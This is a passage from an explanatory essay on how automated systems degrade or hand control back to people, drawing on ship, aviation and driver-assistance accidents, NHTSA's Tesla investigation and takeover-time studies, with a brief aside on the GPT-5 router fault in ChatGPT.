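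Over the next 33.5 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot. At 22:25 on 10 June it ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

This was mode confusion in the strict sense. The officers believed the receiver was using satellites when it was in dead-reckoning mode, although they knew what the letters for that mode meant. The receiver displayed those letters on a screen three inches high in the chart room, behind the main console, and had marked the change with a one-second series of chirps. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The appearance of the position display on the console did not change.

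The officers had come to rely on a louder alarm, which the autopilot sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead-reckoning estimate. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same speed and compass inputs, so they agreed however far the ship had drifted. The NTSB applied Wiener and Curry's term "primary/backup inversion", which describes crews treating a backup alarm as their main source of information.

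The autopilot had stopped correcting for the wind because its inputs showed the ship on track, so a display of steering effort would probably have shown nothing alarming. In this respect the accident differs from Flight 006, although people often group the two. The officers needed an independent measurement of position, and they had one in a Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. But they used the GPS figures for their hourly plots on the chart, which repeated the error. The depth alarm was also set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3. At 3 metres, it might have alerted them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

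Even so, the *Royal Majesty* is better evidence for Bainbridge's conclusion than Flight 006 is. It would have been safer if the receiver had stopped sending positions, because the autopilot would then have switched to its own estimate and highlighted the change on all its displays. Instead, the receiver kept sending plausible positions with a code marking them as invalid, and the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check that code.

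The crew still had chances to catch the error. The second officer did not see an expected buoy but told the master that he had, and he took no action when lookouts reported unfamiliar lights.

Software services can fall back just as quietly. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* describes an automatic router that assigned each prompt to one of four versions of the model, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the day after the launch that the router had been broken for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result.

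ChatGPT kept answering despite the fault. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly* says early users reported basic mistakes in maths and logic and inconsistent code, but it is not known how many of these came from the fault. Users could not tell from a poor answer alone whether the router had failed or the model was not very good, and GPT-5 was so new that they had little idea of how well it normally performed. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

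OpenAI also planned a deliberate fallback in the same product, with smaller versions of the model taking over when users reached their message limits (The Decoder, 2025). Whether the fallback is deliberate or accidental, a user who does not know about it may trust a weaker model as much as the stronger one.

### Reporting the effort

Replying to critics of automation, Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published in a journal in 1990) that the problem was missing feedback. He asked readers to compare a captain who hands the controls to an autopilot with one who hands them to a first officer. As a fault grew, the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". An autopilot would make the same corrections, but the crew would notice them only by chance.

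If the machine shows how hard it is working, operators no longer depend on changes in the process to notice trouble. The controller still suppresses those changes, but the actuator now reveals the fault. In the tank, the valve opens further as the fault grows, so an operator who watches the valve can follow the fault minute by minute until the valve is fully open. Compensation then doesn't have to delay discovery, which greatly weakens the objection to graceful degradation.

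The pilots of Flight 006 could have seen how much the autopilot was compensating for the failed engine, because the autopilot turned the same wheel that they used. Boeing's training manual even told pilots who lost an engine to use the wheel as a gauge, adjusting the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred. The crew knew that the engine had failed but not how much the autopilot was compensating, so Norman's description of them as unaware of the developing problem is only partly right.

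A second case in his paper shows how easily crews miss this cue. In an incident reported in 1987, a flight engineer noticed at 35,000 feet that one fuel tank was losing fuel when it should not have been. The control wheel had been turning in front of both pilots, but the captain saw that it was cocked to the right only after the engineer mentioned the fuel loss. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll, because a leak had left it about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

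Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator. The flight engineer had read the original report but still missed the wheel's position. This was a single trial, but it suggests that a slowly turning wheel is a poor display even for someone who has reason to look at it.

Norman's talkative first officer may also be too hopeful a model, because human crews do not always supply the running commentary he wants from machines. The same paper describes a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer did not realise this, because the captain rarely answered his calls anyway. When captains pretended to be incapacitated in a United Airlines simulator study, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman uses the crash to show that silence is dangerous even without automation.

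He admitted that his remedy was incomplete. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report that the wheel was turning further than usual, he wrote, but nobody yet knew how to build one that would detect every kind of unusual compensation and report it without annoying the crew. Adding an alarm for each case also has a drawback, because cockpits already had many alarms. Wiener and Curry had counted 455 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 747 in 1980.

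### Failing obviously without stopping

A machine can make its failure obvious by stopping, but Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown only where it is simple and cheap. She gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a system that must be stabilised instead. If the controller in the tank stopped controlling at minute 45, its failure would be obvious, but the operator would have about two minutes to respond. Where stopping is dangerous, "fail obviously" has to mean that the machine gives a clear warning while it continues controlling.

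The most useful thing to report is probably how long the automation can keep compensating. At minute 20, the tank's valve is 40% open and opening by 2% a minute, so it will be fully open in 30 minutes. An operator can plan around that time more easily than around a valve position.

On Flight 006, an alert at two thirds of the autopilot's limit would have sounded by 10:13:05, at least 38 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and at least 105 seconds before the captain disconnected it. He was absorbed in the airspeed and might still have missed the alert, so any such alert should also be hard to overlook. After the *Royal Majesty* grounding, the NTSB recommended that critical alarms sound continuously until someone silences them.

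Designers could also have the automation correct only part of a disturbance. Norman thought that automation should become either more intelligent or less so, and a simpler controller would be one way to make it less intelligent. Suppose the tank's controller opened the valve by 20% for every degree above the target, and did nothing else. The temperature would be about half a degree above the target at minute 5, two and a half degrees at minute 25 and four and a half degrees at minute 45. The operator would see this rising trend on the ordinary temperature display. However, control would be less accurate even when there was no fault, which may be acceptable in a tank of warm liquid but less so in an aircraft that has to hold its course and height.

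None of this helps when the controller's own measurements are wrong, as they were on the *Royal Majesty*. A controller that computes its remaining margin from a false position will report a false margin, so the warning has to come from comparing that position with a source that does not share the controller's inputs.

If the controller eventually has to give up control, the position in which it leaves the actuator strongly affects how much time the operator has to respond. If the tank's valve stays 90% open at minute 45 instead of springing shut, the shortfall in cooling starts from zero, and the operator has about 14 minutes before damage begins instead of two. The operator still needs to know that only a tenth of the valve's range is left.

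## Disengaging all at once

When a controller has to stop, the simplest design is for it to give up all its authority in one step. Abrupt disengagement has advantages over a gradual handover.

### The case for a clean break

Switching everything off at once keeps the number of modes down. A car that automates steering and speed separately has four combinations of on and off, and automatic lane changing would make it eight. If any disengagement switches everything off, the driver only has to know whether the automation is on. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) call having fewer modes an intuitive remedy for mode confusion in *Do I have it?*, a survey of car owners run from Delft University of Technology. However, they doubt that strict limits are practical, because regulations and manufacturers' designs vary so much.

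Disengaging all at once also makes it clear who is responsible for steering. The system stops steering entirely, so the driver does not have to guess how much it is still doing, as they would during a gradual handover.

Once the automation disengages, it no longer resists the driver's input. This matters most when the automation is wrong. If the system is following a seam of tar towards the verge and the driver pulls the other way, it should not keep half the steering for another four seconds. In the steering formula from the first section, setting S_a to 0 leaves only the driver's own term, so the car responds to the wheel as it does in manual driving, which most drivers have practised for years. Some other machines do not return to familiar manual control so simply. On Air France Flight 447, the flight controls began to follow different rules after the autopilot disconnected.

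All of this assumes a driver who is ready, because nobody is steering until the driver takes over.

### One second on a bend

During that gap the driver has to notice that the steering has stopped, look at the road, understand what the car is doing, act, and then stabilise the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence that includes getting the hands and feet back to the controls. Moving the arms from another task to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and processing the alert. The steps can also happen out of order, as when a startled driver grabs the wheel before working out the situation.

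How much time there is depends on the road. Suppose the car with lane centring is already in a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The steering cuts out and the front wheels return to straight. If the lane is 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, there is a margin of 0.9 metres on each side. The car carries straight on while the lane curves away from it, so after t seconds it has drifted outwards by about

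y = v²t² / 2R = 0.9t² metres

where v is the speed and R the radius. The car uses up its 0.9-metre margin in 1.0 second. If the driver can notice a drift of 0.2 metres, that takes about 0.5 seconds, so half the time has gone before there is anything to see. A chime at the moment of disengagement would save most of that half second, but the driver would still have to do everything else.

The remaining half second is less useful because the car's sideways speed keeps growing. Putting the wheel back where it was would only stop that growth. To stay inside the line, the driver has to cancel the drift as well as follow the bend. After t seconds the car is moving outwards at 1.8t metres per second and has 0.9(1 − t²) metres left. Stopping the drift in that distance takes a sideways acceleration of 1.8t²/(1 − t²), on top of the 1.8 m/s² needed for the bend. The car therefore has to corner 1/(1 −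 t²) times as hard as it would have in the middle of its lane.

| Driver starts to steer after | Drift so far | Sideways speed | Cornering needed, compared with the bend alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.2 m | 0.9 m/s | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 seconds | 0.4 m | 1.3 m/s | 2.0 times |
| 0.8 seconds | 0.6 m | 1.4 m/s | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 seconds | 0.7 m | 1.6 m/s | 5.3 times |

The last row requires more grip than most road tyres have. A driver who acts at 0.8 seconds can only just keep the car in the lane, and doing so takes a violent steering movement that they must then undo before the car cuts across to the inside of the bend.

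The example is harsh in some ways. Real wheels take a moment to straighten, and there may be an empty hard shoulder beyond the line. Most motorway bends are also gentler. The time to the line is √(2mR)/v, where m is the margin, so a radius of 2,000 metres doubles it to two seconds. On a straight road, a car pointing half a degree off course would take more than three seconds. A disengagement that is harmless on one stretch of road can therefore be nearly impossible to recover from on another stretch a few hundred metres further on.

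### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from the event that required a takeover, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. After that time, the car on the bend would be nearly seven metres off its path, almost two lane widths.

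The comparison is not quite fair, because drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. The mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Within single studies, drivers with a large time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average than drivers with a small one. They used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. But the average in urgent situations was still 2.25 seconds, and even a driver who matched the fastest mean would have to corner nearly twice as hard as the bend requires.

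Some of the other differences were large:

| Comparison within studies | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |

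The result for sound and vibration rests on five or fewer studies. Practice effects cast doubt on the overall average, because 92 of the 129 studies put the same people through more than one condition, whereas a driver on the road may be facing their first takeover in months. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted, and only five studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, since crashes depend on the slowest responses.

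Only 34 of the 520 means came from conditions without a takeover request. Wang (2026) argues that such silent failures are probably more common and more safety-critical in Level 2 cars, yet most research has studied takeovers that the car requests.

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had participants supervise a simulated car on a bend with a radius of 80 metres. The automation began to steer by the wrong amount, without any alert, and the driver took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers varied how long the car would take to leave the lane if the driver did nothing. For each extra second available, drivers reacted about 0.64 seconds later, which added about 0.36 seconds to their safety margin. With 4.7 seconds available, the researchers' fitted line gives a reaction after about 2.7 seconds, with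 2.0 seconds to spare.

Drivers therefore take longer to notice a mild failure but still have more room to respond. Mole and colleagues cite a similar result: *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and Romano, 2019) found that after silent failures, drivers reacted more slowly and less consistently on straight roads than on curves. The pattern cannot continue unchanged down to the one-second bend, where the fitted line would predict a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, less than half the fastest mean that Zhang and colleagues found.

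The drivers in this experiment left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but every trial contained a steering error, though some were negligible, and the drivers' main job was to watch for it. When the researchers simulated plausible failures on real roads, their model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes. In the model, about 61% of the variation in safety margin came from differences between one driver's own responses, and about 35% from differences between drivers. If that holds outside the laboratory, training or excluding slow drivers would remove only part of the problem, because a driver who usually reacts in time will sometimes be late.

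Drivers also respond more slowly with their hands off the wheel. When a Level 2 system failed silently in a study by Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), drivers first steered after 3.7 seconds on average with their hands on the wheel and 8.5 seconds with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers steered before the car crossed the lane boundary, so the car must have drifted far more slowly than in the example. The result is worrying for the hands-off manoeuvres that a UN working party backed in January 2026, since many bends would not allow an extra delay of nearly five seconds.

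### Touching the wheel and controlling the car

Takeover time measures how long a driver takes to first respond, even if the response is wrong. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers under time pressure or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger. Liang (2025) treats takeover time and takeover performance as separate measures in the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, and notes that drivers with longer time budgets generally take over more slowly but perform better.

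After automation switches off, drivers start steering long before their steering settles. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tested drivers in a motion-based simulator on a motorway with gentle curves and analysed results from 37 of them. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both drives, drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds after the switch-off, then over-corrected for another 10 to 15 seconds. Their steering settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds.

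Merat and colleagues interpret the first ten seconds as the time drivers needed to resume control. But the cars' lane position varied least during that time, so the drivers may have been holding the wheel almost still on a road that required little steering. Either way, a researcher who stopped recording when drivers first touched the controls would have missed the over-correction.

Drivers steered more steadily and kept their eyes on the road more consistently when the automation switched off at a fixed time. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect the handover. Their design can't quite establish this, because in the other drive the system handed control only to people who had just been looking away. Zhang and colleagues did find, in a handful of studies, that drivers who could anticipate a request took over about half a second sooner.

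Mental workload can affect the timing and the steering differently. In some trials, Mole and colleagues had drivers count target letters they heard while supervising the car. These drivers took over with about 0.1 seconds less to spare, which hardly matters. The delay meant they needed to steer slightly more than other drivers, but they steered less. They turned the wheel about 12% less than other drivers who took over at an equally urgent moment.

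### When the driver switches off the steering by accident

Drivers should be most ready for a transition when they start it themselves. In simulator experiments, Maggi (2022) found that drivers were generally more engaged in steering after transitions they initiated than after those the system initiated. But a driver can also disengage the automation by accident.

The best-documented cases come from EA22002, an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Autopilot combines Autosteer, Tesla's lane centring, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, its adaptive cruise control. The investigation covered about two million cars and closed in April 2024. NHTSA's summary of its findings, *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024), classifies 111 crashes as ones in which the driver's input inadvertently disengaged Autosteer and the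 car left the road.

In these cases, the automated steering disengaged abruptly but the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering it. This is the "speed only" mode of the three-mode car described earlier, with a driver who presumably believed that everything was still on.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two ways this happened. Some drivers pushed the wheel hard enough to pass the override threshold, and the car then drifted out of its lane. Others made several smaller inputs that together changed the car's heading. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA analysed in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. None of the 111 crashes was fatal, and the 55 cases included one recorded injury. By comparison, 13 of the 211 crashes in which a Tesla ran into something ahead of it were fatal.

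These numbers do not show how often drivers cancel Autosteer by accident, because nobody knows how many did so and recovered. NHTSA began with 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 because it lacked the data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The 111 are about a quarter of the remaining 467. Tesla also does not learn of every crash, because its cars mostly report those that set off airbags or similar devices, and only about 18% of crashes that US police record involve airbags.

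The evidence is also uneven. For crashes up to August 2022, the investigators studied video, event recorders and data logs. For later crashes, which include 56 of the 111, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some. In the detailed document, NHTSA wrote that the driver "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated Autosteer". The closing summary omits "may". A log can record the force on the wheel, but investigators have to infer whether the driver knew that it had turned Autosteer off, and Plum and Shi warn about this kind of inference. Some of these drivers may have overridden the steering on purpose and then failed to steer.

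Still, the design made such accidents plausible. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering and, if the driver persisted past a threshold, switched Autosteer off and left the driver with all of the steering. The other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering at all. It did not publish a comparable count of accidental overrides for the other systems, so there is no direct evidence that their approach prevents these crashes.

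In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled all the cars. The recall notice, reproduced in VehicleFlaws' *Recall 23V838000*, describes the risk that a driver "fails to recognize when Autosteer is canceled or not engaged". The remedy was a software update that, according to Tesla's description quoted by Teslarati, would make visual alerts more prominent, simplify switching Autosteer on and off, add checks on its use, and eventually suspend drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. More prominent visual alerts may help little when a driver is looking elsewhere, since people in the experiments responded much faster to sound and vibration.

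On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened recall query RQ24009 to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars but does not separate accidental overrides from the other types. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when the agency ran tests with the camera obscured, it could not find any difference in when the driver warnings began before and after the update. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, almost 99%, had received the remedy by late January 2026, but this rate does not measure whether the software works.

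### What drivers think they have switched off

A driver who deliberately overrides the steering still has to know what else switches off with it. *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Delft, includes a survey of 838 drivers on who would mainly be steering and controlling the speed after the driver of a partially automated car had braked, turned the wheel or pressed the accelerator.

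Of the respondents, 77% thought the driver would be steering after braking, and 87% thought the driver would be controlling the speed. If the driver turned the wheel, 94% thought the driver would then be steering, but only 46% thought the driver would also be controlling the speed. Respondents were also divided on who would be steering after the driver pressed the accelerator. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so people on both sides seem to have been fairly sure.

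Kim and colleagues compared the answers with the owner's manuals of nine car brands. In all nine, the car kept controlling speed and distance after the driver turned the wheel, contrary to what nearly half the respondents expected. Five brands switched off the steering assistance and four kept it on. Drivers who learn how one brand's system responds may therefore expect the wrong response from another's.

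These are expectations about imaginary situations. Only 284 of the respondents had used lane-keeping assistance, and respondents had read in the introduction that their actions might turn the automation off, which may have nudged them towards answering "the driver". The word "mainly" is also awkward for systems that only assist with steering. But the survey shows, as the crash reports can't, that nearly all respondents knew that turning the wheel gives the driver the steering. The drivers in NHTSA's 111 crashes may well have known this too, but knowing it doesn't help somebody who hasn't realised that they turned the wheel hard enough to trigger the handover.

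The thesis also describes an on-road study that found mode confusion around transitions in a car with several levels of automation. Some owners do not even know which features their car has. Mohammad and colleagues surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars from 2021 or later in which adaptive cruise control and lane keeping were standard equipment. About 17% wrongly believed that their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29% that it had no lane keeping. Owners who were both right and confident tended to mention that they had used the features, that the car gave clear feedback or that the dealer had explained the features. An owner who does not know that the car has lane keeping is unlikely to understand a message that lane keeping has switched off.

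### When drivers understand a clean break

Braking is probably the abrupt handover that drivers understand best. The driver presses the pedal on purpose, usually with their eyes on the road, and feels the car slow down. Most people in the Delft survey expected to be in full control after braking, and braking cancelled the cruise control in all nine brands.

An explicit request is also easy to interpret. When the survey described a Level 3 car asking the driver to take over, fewer than 10% of respondents thought the car would keep performing any of the tasks. Most of them were wrong about the first few seconds, when a Level 3 system is still driving, but the mistake is fairly safe because a driver who thinks they are already in control will start steering. The Delft researchers proposed that all the automated features should switch off after such a request, so that the driver doesn't have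 to guess which ones are still on.

The accidental override of Autosteer has none of these advantages. The driver did not intend it, one function stopped while the other continued, and the car felt much the same until it left its lane. Switching off the cruise control as well would at least let the driver feel the change. An electric car might then slow by 2 metres per second every second if nobody pressed the accelerator. At that rate, it would go from 30 to 20 metres per second in the five seconds within which most of these crashes happened, losing more than half of its kinetic energy. The deceleration would also surprise anyone following closely.

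On the 500-metre bend it would hardly help, because the car would slow only from 30 to 28 metres per second in the one second before it crossed the line. A driver there could understand that the system had switched off, and what had gone with it, and still have no time to act on it.

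## Reducing the machine's authority in steps or by fading

A controller that can still do part of its job can give up its authority gradually. It can step down through intermediate modes, keeping fewer functions at each step, or fade out continuously while the operator takes over. Both designs give the operator more time, but the operator has to use part of it to work out how much the machine is still doing.

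### Airbus's flight-control laws

The best-documented example of reducing a machine's authority in steps comes from airliners. On an Airbus A330, the pilot's side-stick sends electrical signals to five computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The rules for that calculation are called a control law. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority BEA, describes three main laws.

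The aircraft usually flies in normal law. Pulling the stick back commands a load factor, the force that people on board feel as g, and moving it sideways commands a roll rate. The computers also enforce limits, known as protections, on pitch and bank angles, load factor, speed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). If the angle of attack grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back.

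| Law | Stick forwards or back commands | Stick sideways commands | Protections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | All |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Load factor, and sometimes weaker speed protections |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of the surfaces | Load factor, and sometimes weaker speed protections |
| Direct | Position of the surfaces | Position of the surfaces | None |

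When the flight controls step down to alternate or direct law, the computers no longer prevent a stall, and the pilots have to avoid one themselves. If the angle of attack gets too high, a synthetic voice warns them by calling out "stall, stall", followed by a sound like a cricket.

The computers step down when they can no longer rely on their data. Three units measure the airspeed, and the computers normally use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much from each other, the computers reject them as well and switch to alternate 2. They also switch if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

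### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Shortly after 02:10, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that the A330 uses to measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, and at about the same moment the flight controls changed from normal law to alternate 2B law. The autothrust disconnected about five seconds later.

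The pilots therefore received two handovers at once. The autopilot lost all its authority abruptly, with an alarm, while the flight-control computers lost only some of theirs and continued to translate stick movements into commands.

The copilot who was flying moved the stick from side to side, almost to its stops, and pulled it back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed as it gained height. At 02:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell until it hit the sea at 02:14:28, killing everyone on board. The left-hand display had shown the wrong airspeed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for at most 61.

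The cockpit's central warning display showed the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of law, but not that the measured airspeeds disagreed. The copilot who was not flying worked this out within 11 seconds and said "we've lost the speeds", but neither pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The message about the change of law included the words "PROT LOST", which appear for every version of alternate law. In alternate law 2B, the computers have rejected all three airspeed sources, so the speed protections are completely lost, but only a small red flag beside the speed scale indicated this.

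The copilot who was not flying also read out "alternate law protections", so the aircraft had displayed the new mode and at least one pilot had noticed it. However, BEA thinks the other copilot may not have understood what the change meant. He may have shared a common belief among pilots that the aircraft could not stall, which would have been correct a minute earlier, before the mode changed. The investigators could not ask him, and they offer this only as a possibility.

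The handling gave him little help. In alternate 2B law, the aircraft responds to pulling and pushing the stick much as it does in normal law, but it responds differently to sideways movements. BEA suggests that this difference may partly explain why he pulled so hard. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to keep pulling further back as the speed falls towards a stall. The A330 in this law doesn't require that, and with too little thrust it would slow down until it stalled without anyone touching the stick. The automation that was still working had removed a cue the pilot needed, which is close to Bainbridge's complaint about graceful degradation.

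The flight director may have caused a more specific mode confusion. It draws two bars on each pilot's main display to show which way to steer. The bars disappeared when the computers lost the airspeed, but the function stayed switched on, so they came back without any command whenever two airspeed readings agreed again. Before the failure, the bars had guided the pilots to hold their altitude. When the bars reappeared at 02:10:26, they guided the pilots to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, and from 02:10:42 at 1,400 feet per minute. The only notice of the new mode was a line of text, which neither pilot read out. BEA thinks the copilot probably followed the bars, perhaps believing they would keep him at his cruising level.

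### A warning that stopped as the stall got worse

The stall warning had replaced the protection against stalling, but it failed in the conditions the crew had reached. It depended on angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to work. To avoid false alarms, the designers had the computers discard these readings when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. At about 02:11:45 the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees, the measured speeds fell below that threshold, and the warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. The captain had returned to the cockpit a few seconds earlier.

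The warning later started again ten times. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded. At least twice, he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have wrongly concluded that he should pull back rather than lower the nose.

The pilots had earlier reasons to distrust the stall warning. It had sounded twice for a fraction of a second just after the autopilot disconnected, and pilots in similar incidents had taken such short bursts for false alarms. Another alert, for leaving the assigned altitude, had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning, so they may not have recognised it. BEA considers that it was probably too late to save the aircraft by the time the warning began stopping and restarting.

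### What the accident shows about stepping down

The remaining control law was good enough to fly on. When BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without any pilot input, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The crew did not need to pull up, and doing less would have given them time to find the procedure.

Other crews had coped with the same handover. BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law, though in one case the change was only temporary. The stall warning activated in nine. Every aircraft stayed within its safe range of speed and altitude, and apart from five deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. None of these crews appears to have carried out the unreliable-airspeed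 procedure, and four did not correctly identify the problem. A crew could therefore misunderstand the failure and still be safe if they kept the aircraft roughly level.

These cases do not show how often crews cope, because BEA had to leave out several known events for lack of information. They also make it hard to blame the accident on the stepwise reduction in automation itself, because Flight 447's crew had the same kind of aircraft and the same change of control law but responded differently. BEA's explanation includes surprise, poor coordination between the copilots, and their lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

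We also cannot tell from the accident whether an abrupt change would have been safer. If the computers had dropped straight to direct law, the pilots would have had a simpler mode to understand, but they would also have had to control every surface by hand, in turbulence, with a narrow margin between cruising speed and the stall. Alternate 2B lacked a clear name of its own, a display of what it no longer did, and warnings that worked throughout the conditions it allowed. The accident supports the narrower conclusion that an intermediate mode needs all three.

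### How quickly modes multiply

Reducing authority in steps also gives the operator more modes to learn. Suppose a car automates four functions: steering, speed control, lane changing and emergency braking. If each can be on or off, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If each can also be in a reduced state, such as steering that works only on gentle bends, there are 3⁴ = 81.

The 65 additional combinations all include at least one reduced function, and reduced functions are the hardest to interpret. The driver has to do the job when a function is off and supervise the machine when it is on. When a function is reduced, the driver knows that the machine will do some of the job, but not when it will stop. There are also many more changes to notice. In any of the 81 combinations, each of the four functions can move to either of its two other states, which gives 81 × 4 × 2 = 648 possible changes,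 too many for any driver to learn, although a program could check them all.

Designers can rule out most of these combinations. If the functions always step down one at a time in the same order, there are eight steps and nine modes. If all four step down together, there are three modes. The drawback is that the car loses functions that still work. A fault in a rear-facing sensor might affect only lane changing, but stepping all the functions down together would also weaken emergency braking.

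Under Degani and Heymann's standard, a display only has to distinguish the combinations that require different actions, so it could show what the driver must now do. "PROT LOST" instead showed what had happened to the computers, and the pilots had to work out what they now had to avoid.

### Asking, waiting and stopping

Rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways use a short fixed sequence. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping systems, which allow the driver to do something else while the car drives. The sequence has three stages:

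1. The system issues a transition demand, which is the regulation's term for a takeover request.
2. During a waiting period, the system keeps driving while the driver gets ready to take over.
3. If the driver does not respond, the system carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it slows the car down and stops it.

In the introduction to an earlier version, UNECE notes that the system must switch off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else as soon as it issues the demand. A driver watching a film then has an obvious sign that something has changed, even if they miss the message.

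During the waiting period, the system does all the driving until the driver takes over, which avoids the uncertainty of a gradual handover. In the manoeuvre that follows the waiting period, the system slows the car but stays in control. The arrangement is therefore closer to traded control with a long notice period than to a gradual reduction in the machine's authority.

To illustrate how much time this can provide, suppose the system waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

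| Speed at the request | Distance covered while waiting | Time and distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 4 seconds, 35 m | 14 seconds, about 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 9 seconds, 163 m | 19 seconds, about 520 m |

The two speeds are the regulation's original and current limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page from a database of vehicle rules, records that the version in force from January 2021 applied to systems that drive at up to 60 km/h. It also records that a later amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimum-risk manoeuvres. At the higher speed, the car needs more than twice as much drivable road after it signals the driver to take over.

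A car may not have enough time for a gradual handover. If its map shows that the motorway ends in two kilometres, it can issue a takeover request early. If its main computer fails, it cannot keep driving normally for another ten seconds, and a backup has to steer and brake. A gradual handover works only if some system on board can complete it.

### When the car stops in a live lane

A stop is the simplest fallback state to define, and the driver can hardly misunderstand it. But a car that stops in a traffic lane is an obstacle for everyone behind it, and two crashes in the United States in October 2025 show that this can be fatal. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes an investigation by the news site Electrek, which matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with the regulator.

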